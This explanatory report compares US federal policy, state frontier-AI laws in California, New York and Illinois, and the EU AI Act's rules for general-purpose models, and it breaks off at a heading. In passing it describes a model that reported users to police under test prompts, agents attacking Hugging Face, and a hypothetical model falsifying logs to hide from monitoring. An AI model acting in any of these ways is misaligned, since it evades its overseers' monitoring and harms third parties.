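# Legislators, Security Agencies and Police in the Governance of Advanced AI

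## The institutions, their powers and the dispute over their role

Governing advanced AI means setting safety rules for the most capable AI systems, checking that the companies behind them follow those rules, and dealing with the damage when something goes wrong. Private companies build the systems and make most daily decisions about their safety. Among public authorities, legislators write laws, national security agencies assess dangers related to weapons, espionage and war, and police and prosecutors act when someone may have committed a crime. People disagree about how to divide the work of governance among these authorities and the companies.

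A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company described as highly proficient at finding flaws in computer code. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) lists the model among the reasons for the US government's change of course. Matthew Guariglia told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that a model at the frontier today will probably no longer be there in a couple of months (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains and releases frontier models.

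An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line. In Guariglia's example, a plain language model can read a program and list its bugs, while an agent with access to email can also send the list to somebody. Safeguards are the technical limits and usage rules that keep a model from doing harmful things or helping people do them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, put extra protections against biological misuse on their newest systems in 2025. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, as a US government institute could do under agreements it signed with the same two companies in 2024.

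### What each institution can do

Legislators write statutes, hold hearings and control the budgets of the other institutions in this report. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center points out that in the United States only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test frontier models and perhaps license them, and describes Congress as missing in action. State legislatures can pass their own AI laws, as California did in September 2025.

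National security agencies use secret information about threats to test models. The best known in this field is the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and secures classified networks. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, its director also determines which models have cyber capabilities above a classified threshold. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm covers nuclear and radiological risk. Security agencies also advise on export controls, but the Commerce Department, a civilian department, has the legal power to restrict exports of sensitive technology.

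Security agencies are also customers, and a large customer can set terms. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered them to ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The government can therefore put pressure on its AI suppliers over their safeguards without any new statute.

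Police and federal investigators look into crimes, prosecutors bring charges, and state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, can investigate and sue companies under state law. Much of the law they use is older than advanced AI. The June 2026 order told the Justice Department to give priority to cybercrime committed with the help of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order pointed prosecutors to existing statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Those statutes suit cases where a person uses a model to break into a computer, but are much less suited to an agent that does so on its own, because such charges normally require a human who meant to do it.

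### The information gap

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, call AI risk "a public problem in private hands". Government laboratories led the development of nuclear weapons, and a defence research agency paid for the early internet, so the state understood both technologies before private firms did. Private firms understood modern AI first, and they own almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States. A developer knows how it trained a model, what the model did in internal tests and what people now use it for, but the state learns this only if somebody discloses it.

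However, the state has knowledge that developers lack, including classified facts about nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb, a tester has to ask it hard questions and judge whether the answers are right. A company without access to the classified facts may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from one that is confident but wrong. Since early 2024 Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, to assess its models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that national laboratories continue similar work on chemical and biological risks, using classified datasets.

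The state can also force people and companies to comply. A legislature can demand reports under threat of a fine, a court can issue a search warrant, and an export authority can stop a sale. A developer can suspend a customer's account, but it cannot search a suspect's home or make a rival delay a release.

Governments and AI developers each need what the other has, and as of late 2025 the exchange depended almost entirely on goodwill. Egan and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that goodwill will last. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google promised to report publicly on its systems' capabilities, but about a year later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro with no such documentation. It published a brief summary after three weeks and a fuller safety evaluation after more than a month. Companies can also be criticised for candour, as Anthropic was when it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, under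 certain test prompts, tried to report users' misconduct to the police and to journalists. Testers later found the same behaviour in competitors' models. Another developer, which Egan and colleagues do not name, reportedly received legal advice against working with the government on weapons-related tests, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation. That account is second-hand, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

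### The case for involving security agencies and police

Egan and colleagues hold that the federal government must take a stronger part, and secret knowledge is only the first of their reasons. Testing a frontier model before release also gives the government time to prepare. Once a leading model shows an ability, cheaper and openly downloadable models, including some from abroad, reliably show it soon afterwards. A government that sees the ability early can strengthen hospitals, power grids or disease surveillance before the ability spreads. The time available may be short. In one survey, most expert virologists expected that no AI model would outperform a top virology team on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched such teams in 2025.

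Competition between companies is a separate argument for giving safety requirements legal force. Careful testing delays a release, and a firm that waits may lose customers to one that does not. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, industry and cybersecurity. They then rated four ways of getting AI developers to protect their systems.

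| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood that developers comply | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government under a new statute | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation as a condition of selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Light |

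The ratings are the researchers' judgement rather than measurements, and they cover only protection against theft and misuse. Even so, the approach with the most legal force clearly also places the heaviest burden on the industry. Mitch and colleagues make the choice depend on how severe the risk is. Someone who expects catastrophe has reason to accept that burden, while someone who sees less danger has reason to prefer the lighter schemes.

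Experience with emergencies also matters. An accident or attack starting with an AI system may affect banks, telephone networks and hospitals on the same day, and no developer has authority over any of them. CSET wants the Department of Homeland Security to lead preparations for AI emergencies because it already coordinates the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, but CSET says the department and its partners need more AI expertise to do this. Egan and colleagues want officials and companies to rehearse incidents together regularly, and they want a formal review after each real incident.

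### The case against

Guariglia, a policy analyst at the civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation, worries first about surveillance. Following one person used to take a great deal of work, which protected everyone else from being followed. AI removes much of that work. A language model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their visits to the mosque's website, their reactions to its social media posts and their phone's location during services. An agency could do this for huge numbers of people without suspecting any of them of a crime.

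The 2026 memorandum forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The scope of that ban depends on what the government counts as surveillance. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that official reassurances leave out the records of movements and contacts that agencies buy from data brokers, and the foreign intelligence programmes that collect Americans' messages without a warrant. In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Guariglia was still urging Congress to enact it two years later.

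Guariglia also points to a conflict inside the agencies. The NSA employs both defenders, who want every software flaw repaired, and spies, who want some left open. It once kept a flaw called EternalBlue secret for its own use, and hostile states and criminals later exploited it. AI makes flaws easier to find, so outsiders will rediscover more of them and a secret stockpile will lose its value sooner. Guariglia concludes that the government should commit to disclosure. His argument also bears on model testing, though he does not take it that far. An agency that measures how well a model breaks into software also learns which software it can break into.

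Secrecy makes all of this hard to check. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, accepts that a classified test keeps adversaries from learning what the government can detect. But she objects that outsiders cannot then contest the result. Regulators of medicines and vehicles work from published criteria and leave records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. As Hickok reads it, the June 2026 order requires no unclassified report to Congress, gives government auditors no role and provides no way to obtain the criteria through a freedom of information request.

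The agencies also want to use the technology themselves. The 2026 memorandum calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay", and it gives agencies 120 days to update their purchasing to close the gap between what the public can use and what their own staff have. An agency ordered to adopt a product quickly is poorly placed to judge whether that product should be delayed. The memorandum also requires testing for reliability and control, which answers part of this objection. EPIC, a privacy group, is not satisfied, and in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) it dismisses the language on constitutional rights and privacy as lip service.

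The most practical objection is that the agencies have lost too many skilled staff. According to the Brennan Center, the Trump administration has cut the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA escaped deep cuts but lost leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge. Secret knowledge is of limited use without people who also understand the models, and the memorandum itself tells agencies to use special pay and hiring powers and to start a reserve of outside experts. This objection weakens the case for the agencies more than the others do, because it concerns whether they can do the work at all, but it is also the easiest to resolve if Congress provides the money.

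The two camps agree more than their language suggests. Egan and colleagues want a civilian body in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to lead on AI risk, and the security agencies to supply specialist knowledge. Hickok would also build on CAISI's work, under a public standard. CSET wants the NSA to help companies guard their models against theft, but still sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive findings. Nearly everyone in this debate wants the state to be involved, but they disagree about how much of its work can be secret and who checks the agencies that do it.

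### US federal policy from October 2023 to January 2025

None of the measures described here is still in force. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War-era grant of power to the president to ensure the nation's defence. The duty fell on companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as designing biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. These companies did not need permission to train or release a model, but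 they had to tell the government about their training plans, about who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and how they protected them, and about the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Until officials settled on a better definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second also had to report. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days.

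A national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 divided the testing among agencies. Under the text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, led voluntary, unclassified tests before release, and was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days if companies cooperated. The NSA had 120 days to build classified tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. Biden also pressed the agencies to adopt AI themselves, but the institute did not evaluate models for the government's own national security use. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and the White House formally notified Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). On 23 January he told officials to end Biden's measures regulating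 advanced models. The 2024 memorandum remained in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump replaced it with his own. The reporting duty did not outlast the 2023 order, and Egan and colleagues found that by November 2025 developers were sharing information about their models with the federal government only voluntarily.

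## State lawmakers and frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The reporting duty Biden had imposed ended in January 2025, and Congress passed no statute to replace it. California's legislature had already tried to regulate frontier models. In August 2024 it passed Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced earlier that year.

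### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took at least $100 million of computing power to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them as so advanced that none was yet known to exist. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives a second threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in Biden's order, and reports that the bill also applied to outsiders who spent at least $10 million modifying such a model. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

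Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, names OpenAI among the opponents and says the bill would impose a form of liability on developers. Google and Meta also opposed it. Liability particularly worried companies such as Meta that published their models' weights, because anyone can download and alter such a model and its developer cannot recall it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

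Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that such a law could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a reason to add small models to the bill, but a weak reason to leave the large ones unregulated. It also fits poorly with the law he signed exactly a year later, which dropped the liability provisions but kept the computing threshold.

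### The working group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group reported in June 2025. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists transparency and incident reporting among the group's recommendations, and calls SB 53, the bill Wiener based on them, a weaker sequel to SB 1047. SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

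The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers and sets heavier duties for large ones. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, but the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties only from large ones.

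A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, which capabilities the company treats as dangerous, how it reduces the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

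Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, no later than the day of release, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-related details, but they must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full version for five years.

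Under the act, a single incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Large developers assess this risk for models they use only inside the company, and normally send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. The summaries are not public.

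Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers the following events:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

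Because of the injury condition, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable if nobody gets hurt, even though the thieves could then remove the model's safeguards and use it as they liked. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the incident is probably not reportable either, unless the agent deceived its developer along the way or did damage on a very large scale.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely counts as large. The penalty applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, materially false statements and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting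 channel.

### Regulating the auditors

SB 53 requires a company to explain how it uses outside assessors, but it does not require an audit. An earlier version would have required developers to undergo annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis. The legislature removed that requirement before the final vote, and in 2026 it turned its attention to the auditors.

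Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive explains that SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the bill's January 2026 version, which would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety. The version that passed instead gives the existing Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to certify the independent organisations.

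To certify AI auditors, California will have to decide what counts as independence. *California is deciding who may verify AI* gives an awkward example. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. For the investigation, METR used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided for free, and the model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR may well have reached the right conclusions. Few non-profits could have paid for that access themselves, so a rule against such help might leave California with independent auditors who can't do the work.

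### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* reports that she signed on condition that the legislature amend the act to bring it closer to California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

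The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original text with one that repeats California's definitions almost word for word, but it goes further than California on supervision. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will receive the reports and can write further rules. Large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay its running costs. A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

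Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law requires an annual independent audit, which California and New York law do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the developer's compliance and internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

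| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
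| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose a large developer sells a model nationwide and also uses it for its own work. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 February 2027, its engineers establish that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to hide from the company's monitoring. The behaviour did not arise in a test designed to provoke it and has harmed nobody, but the engineers agree that it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report to New York's new office, and to the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois, by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It has until Tuesday, 16 February, to report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

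The three states require nearly identical reports, so one document could serve all three. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and each state's reporting system must also record whether the company was using the model internally. If the engineers discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours, in this case Tuesday morning. The developer then reports to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, which may be the police.

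The deadlines are less clear if the engineers have good reason to suspect an incident on Monday but confirm it only on Friday. The Illinois deadline runs from when the developer knows enough for a reasonable belief, so it passes on Thursday, before the confirmation. California's runs from discovery, and a developer could argue that it discovered the incident on Friday, which would give it until Saturday, 20 February. New York's act mentions both a determination and a reasonable belief as starting points, so a court may have to decide which governs.

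None of these reports is open to public records requests. Each state will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents every year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and encourages candour, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether an agency responded well to a particular report.

### Where legislators got their expertise

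Few legislators could judge for themselves whether 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a sensible threshold. In California they relied first on committee staff, who write a public analysis of each bill. Some of the staff's material came from people inside AI companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for example, opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter in which current and former OpenAI employees complained that developers had only weak obligations to share what they knew about the risks.

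Outside groups also bring bills to legislators and help to draft them. The California Legislature's analysis of *SB 53* (2025) names three advocacy organisations as the source of the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. SB 813 came from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI.

The working group brought scientific and legal authority that staff and advocates lacked. But it was a temporary body, and the governor chose its leaders just after vetoing a bill. Its recommendations limited what the legislature could plausibly ask him to sign. The legislature did not follow all of them, and it removed from SB 53 the audits meant to carry out the group's advice on outside assessment.

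Fellowships supply expertise for longer. The California Council on Science and Technology places scientists and engineers in the state's legislative offices for a year at a time, and TechCongress does the same with technologists in the US Congress. Private donors pay for much of this work, which has caused arguments. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI catastrophes, funded a Horizon Institute for Public Service programme that placed fellows in congressional offices dealing with AI. A legislator who gets a free adviser should probably ask who is paying, whether it is a company or people who fear what the company is building.

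Legislators with technical training need less of this help. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, has a master's degree in computer science and used to work for the data analysis company Palantir. A member like him can question a lobbyist's technical claim on the spot, but such members are rare and a legislature cannot rely on having one.

New York and Illinois also saved work by copying California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. Both legislatures copied its mistakes too, so all three laws leave out the theft of model weights when nobody is hurt. California's act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers each year, but this review does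 not cover the definition of an incident.

The US Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study technical questions for it, under a board divided equally between the parties and between the two houses. The office produced about 750 reports before Congress cut off its funding in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does some similar work. An office of this kind could have told members of both parties what a computing threshold does and does not measure, so that they did not have to rely on a company, an advocacy group or a governor's appointees.

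### Lobbying and election spending

The technology industry ran large lobbying campaigns over SB 1047, and MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* predicted a similar effort against the RAISE Act. Developers were also spending more on federal lobbying. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

Election spending soon far exceeded those sums. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers wanted a single, light national framework for AI in place of state laws. Meta set up its own committees, including one for California's state elections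 with an initial $20 million.

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025, when he was running for a seat in the US House of Representatives. The choice warned other state legislators, few of whom have ever faced such a well-funded opponent. It also gave Bores more publicity than a state assembly member could normally buy.

The industry spent on both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Its support is partly self-interested, because it already publishes a safety framework and loses little when the law makes its competitors publish one. Still, Leading the Future alone started with five times what Anthropic gave, and a hundred times the largest penalty for a violation of SB 53.

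### Did the industry write the rules?

Critics of the state laws often claim that AI companies wrote them. Amendments rarely record which lobbyists sought them, but comparing successive versions of the bills can at least show who benefited from the changes.

Most changes to the California legislation helped developers. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's liability provisions and shutdown requirement. The California Legislature's list of late amendments to SB 53 shows that the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost the whistleblower protections, and assessments of models used inside a company were no longer to be made public.

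New York's law changed even more between its two versions. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed that June, prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that prohibition. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

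New York also lost three provisions from the June 2025 version when it adopted California's wording. That version would have let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop a violation, and demand a safety protocol with almost no redactions. It would also have required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights whenever it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured.

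A few changes, however, made the rules stricter. The original RAISE Act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, whereas the amended act sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50. New York also gained the office with rule-making power and the registration requirement. Illinois then brought back independent audits, starting two years earlier than California had once planned, with penalties of up to $3 million for companies that skip them. The industry probably did not ask for any of these changes.

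New York's Senate passed the original RAISE Act almost unanimously, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). These votes do not suggest that the legislatures were the main obstacle to stronger laws. The governors insisted on weaker terms, in California through a veto and in New York as a condition for signing. Because a governor can stop a bill alone, the governor's office is an obvious place for companies to concentrate their lobbying.

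The way the laws work gives critics better evidence. Each developer, rather than the legislature, decides in its own framework which capabilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. The attorney general can punish a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a poor one. A company can weaken an inconvenient commitment, publish a justification within 30 days and remain within the law. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice.

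Making a voluntary practice mandatory still has some value. Google broke no American law when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the documentation it had promised. A similar release today would break California's law if the model had been trained with enough computing power to be covered. Developers kept control over the decision to release a model and kept the penalties low, but they failed to prevent mandatory reporting and, in Illinois, mandatory audits, so the charge that the industry wrote the rules goes too far.

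### The federal attempt to override state law

Companies that fail to block a state law can ask the federal government to override it, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the provision. Congress has since considered other bills but has not settled the question.

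President Trump then moved against state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force within the Justice Department, whose only job would be to challenge those laws in court. The order listed possible grounds, including that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or violates companies' right to free speech by forcing them to disclose information. Trump also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them.

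A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges. Its commerce argument looks weak against laws like these. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law on how farmers keep pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The free speech argument may be a greater threat to SB 53 and similar laws, because nearly all their requirements are disclosures. However, courts often let states require businesses to make factual statements, particularly about safety.

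The best case for pre-emption starts with the national effect of the states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively created a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois therefore make rules for people in other states, who cannot vote for them. If the danger is a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid, the whole country has an interest in the response, and the federal government holds the secret information needed to judge the danger. The Trump administration also objects to a patchwork of state laws (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), and a fourth or fifth state could easily add a requirement that contradicts the others. California and Illinois evidently value uniformity too, since both prohibit their own cities from regulating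 in this field.

The best argument against pre-emption is that there is very little federal law to replace the state laws. The industry accord that the White House brokered in September 2026 is voluntary, so displacing the state laws now would leave no legal duty anywhere in the United States to publish a safety framework or report a critical safety incident. Pritzker made this argument when he signed the Illinois law, and the Daily Herald quotes him as saying that many in Washington are "captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated industry. The objection that state laws create a patchwork is also weaker against these three laws than against most, because they share their definitions and most of their paperwork. MultiState (2025) suggested that such alignment could strengthen them against a pre-emption challenge.

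On balance, the case against federal preemption is stronger as long as Congress offers no replacement for the state laws, which already allow for one. California and New York can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least as strict as their own. A developer that follows the federal rules then satisfies the state's reporting duty, although New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois accepts federal compliance in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require equivalent independent audits. Congress could therefore give companies a single reporting system without overriding any of the three laws.

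## The European Union's civilian regulator for general-purpose AI

The European Union has a binding law on frontier models for its whole market, while the US Congress has passed no such law. The EU law, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The AI Office in Brussels supervises the developers of these models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

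The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than an independent agency. References to the office in the Act legally mean the Commission. It is a civilian body with no intelligence or military role, whereas in the United States the director of the NSA decides which models pass a classified cyber threshold.

### What developers must do

Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has some basic duties, wherever it is based. Under *Article 53* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, it must keep technical documentation for the authorities and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material.

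Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger that a highly capable model could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and says its criteria include test results, the number of users and access to tools. The Commission can therefore regulate a cheap but dangerous general-purpose model, which addresses part of Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

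*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out four further duties for developers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay";
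- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

Unlike California's attorney general, the EU's regulator can find a developer's security inadequate even if the developer kept every promise it made. The Act is vaguer than the American state laws about how soon developers must report incidents, because Article 55 sets no deadline in hours or days.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement against developers of general-purpose models started on time.

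### The Commission's powers since August 2026

If the AI Office suspects that a new model can plan attacks on power stations and that its developer tested it carelessly, it will probably start by talking to the company. On its help desk for the Act, the European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice", and it held them for a year before it could punish anyone. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but they do not need its permission to release one.

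If talks do not settle the matter, the Commission can formally request documents and information under Article 91. It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. The office can also evaluate a model without first requesting information when it is investigating a systemic risk.

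Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. Because an order to reduce a risk depends on an evaluation, the office can't make much use of that power without people who can test models well.

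*Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for developers with turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently breaching the rules, or for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

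### How experts, companies and governments wrote the Code of Practice

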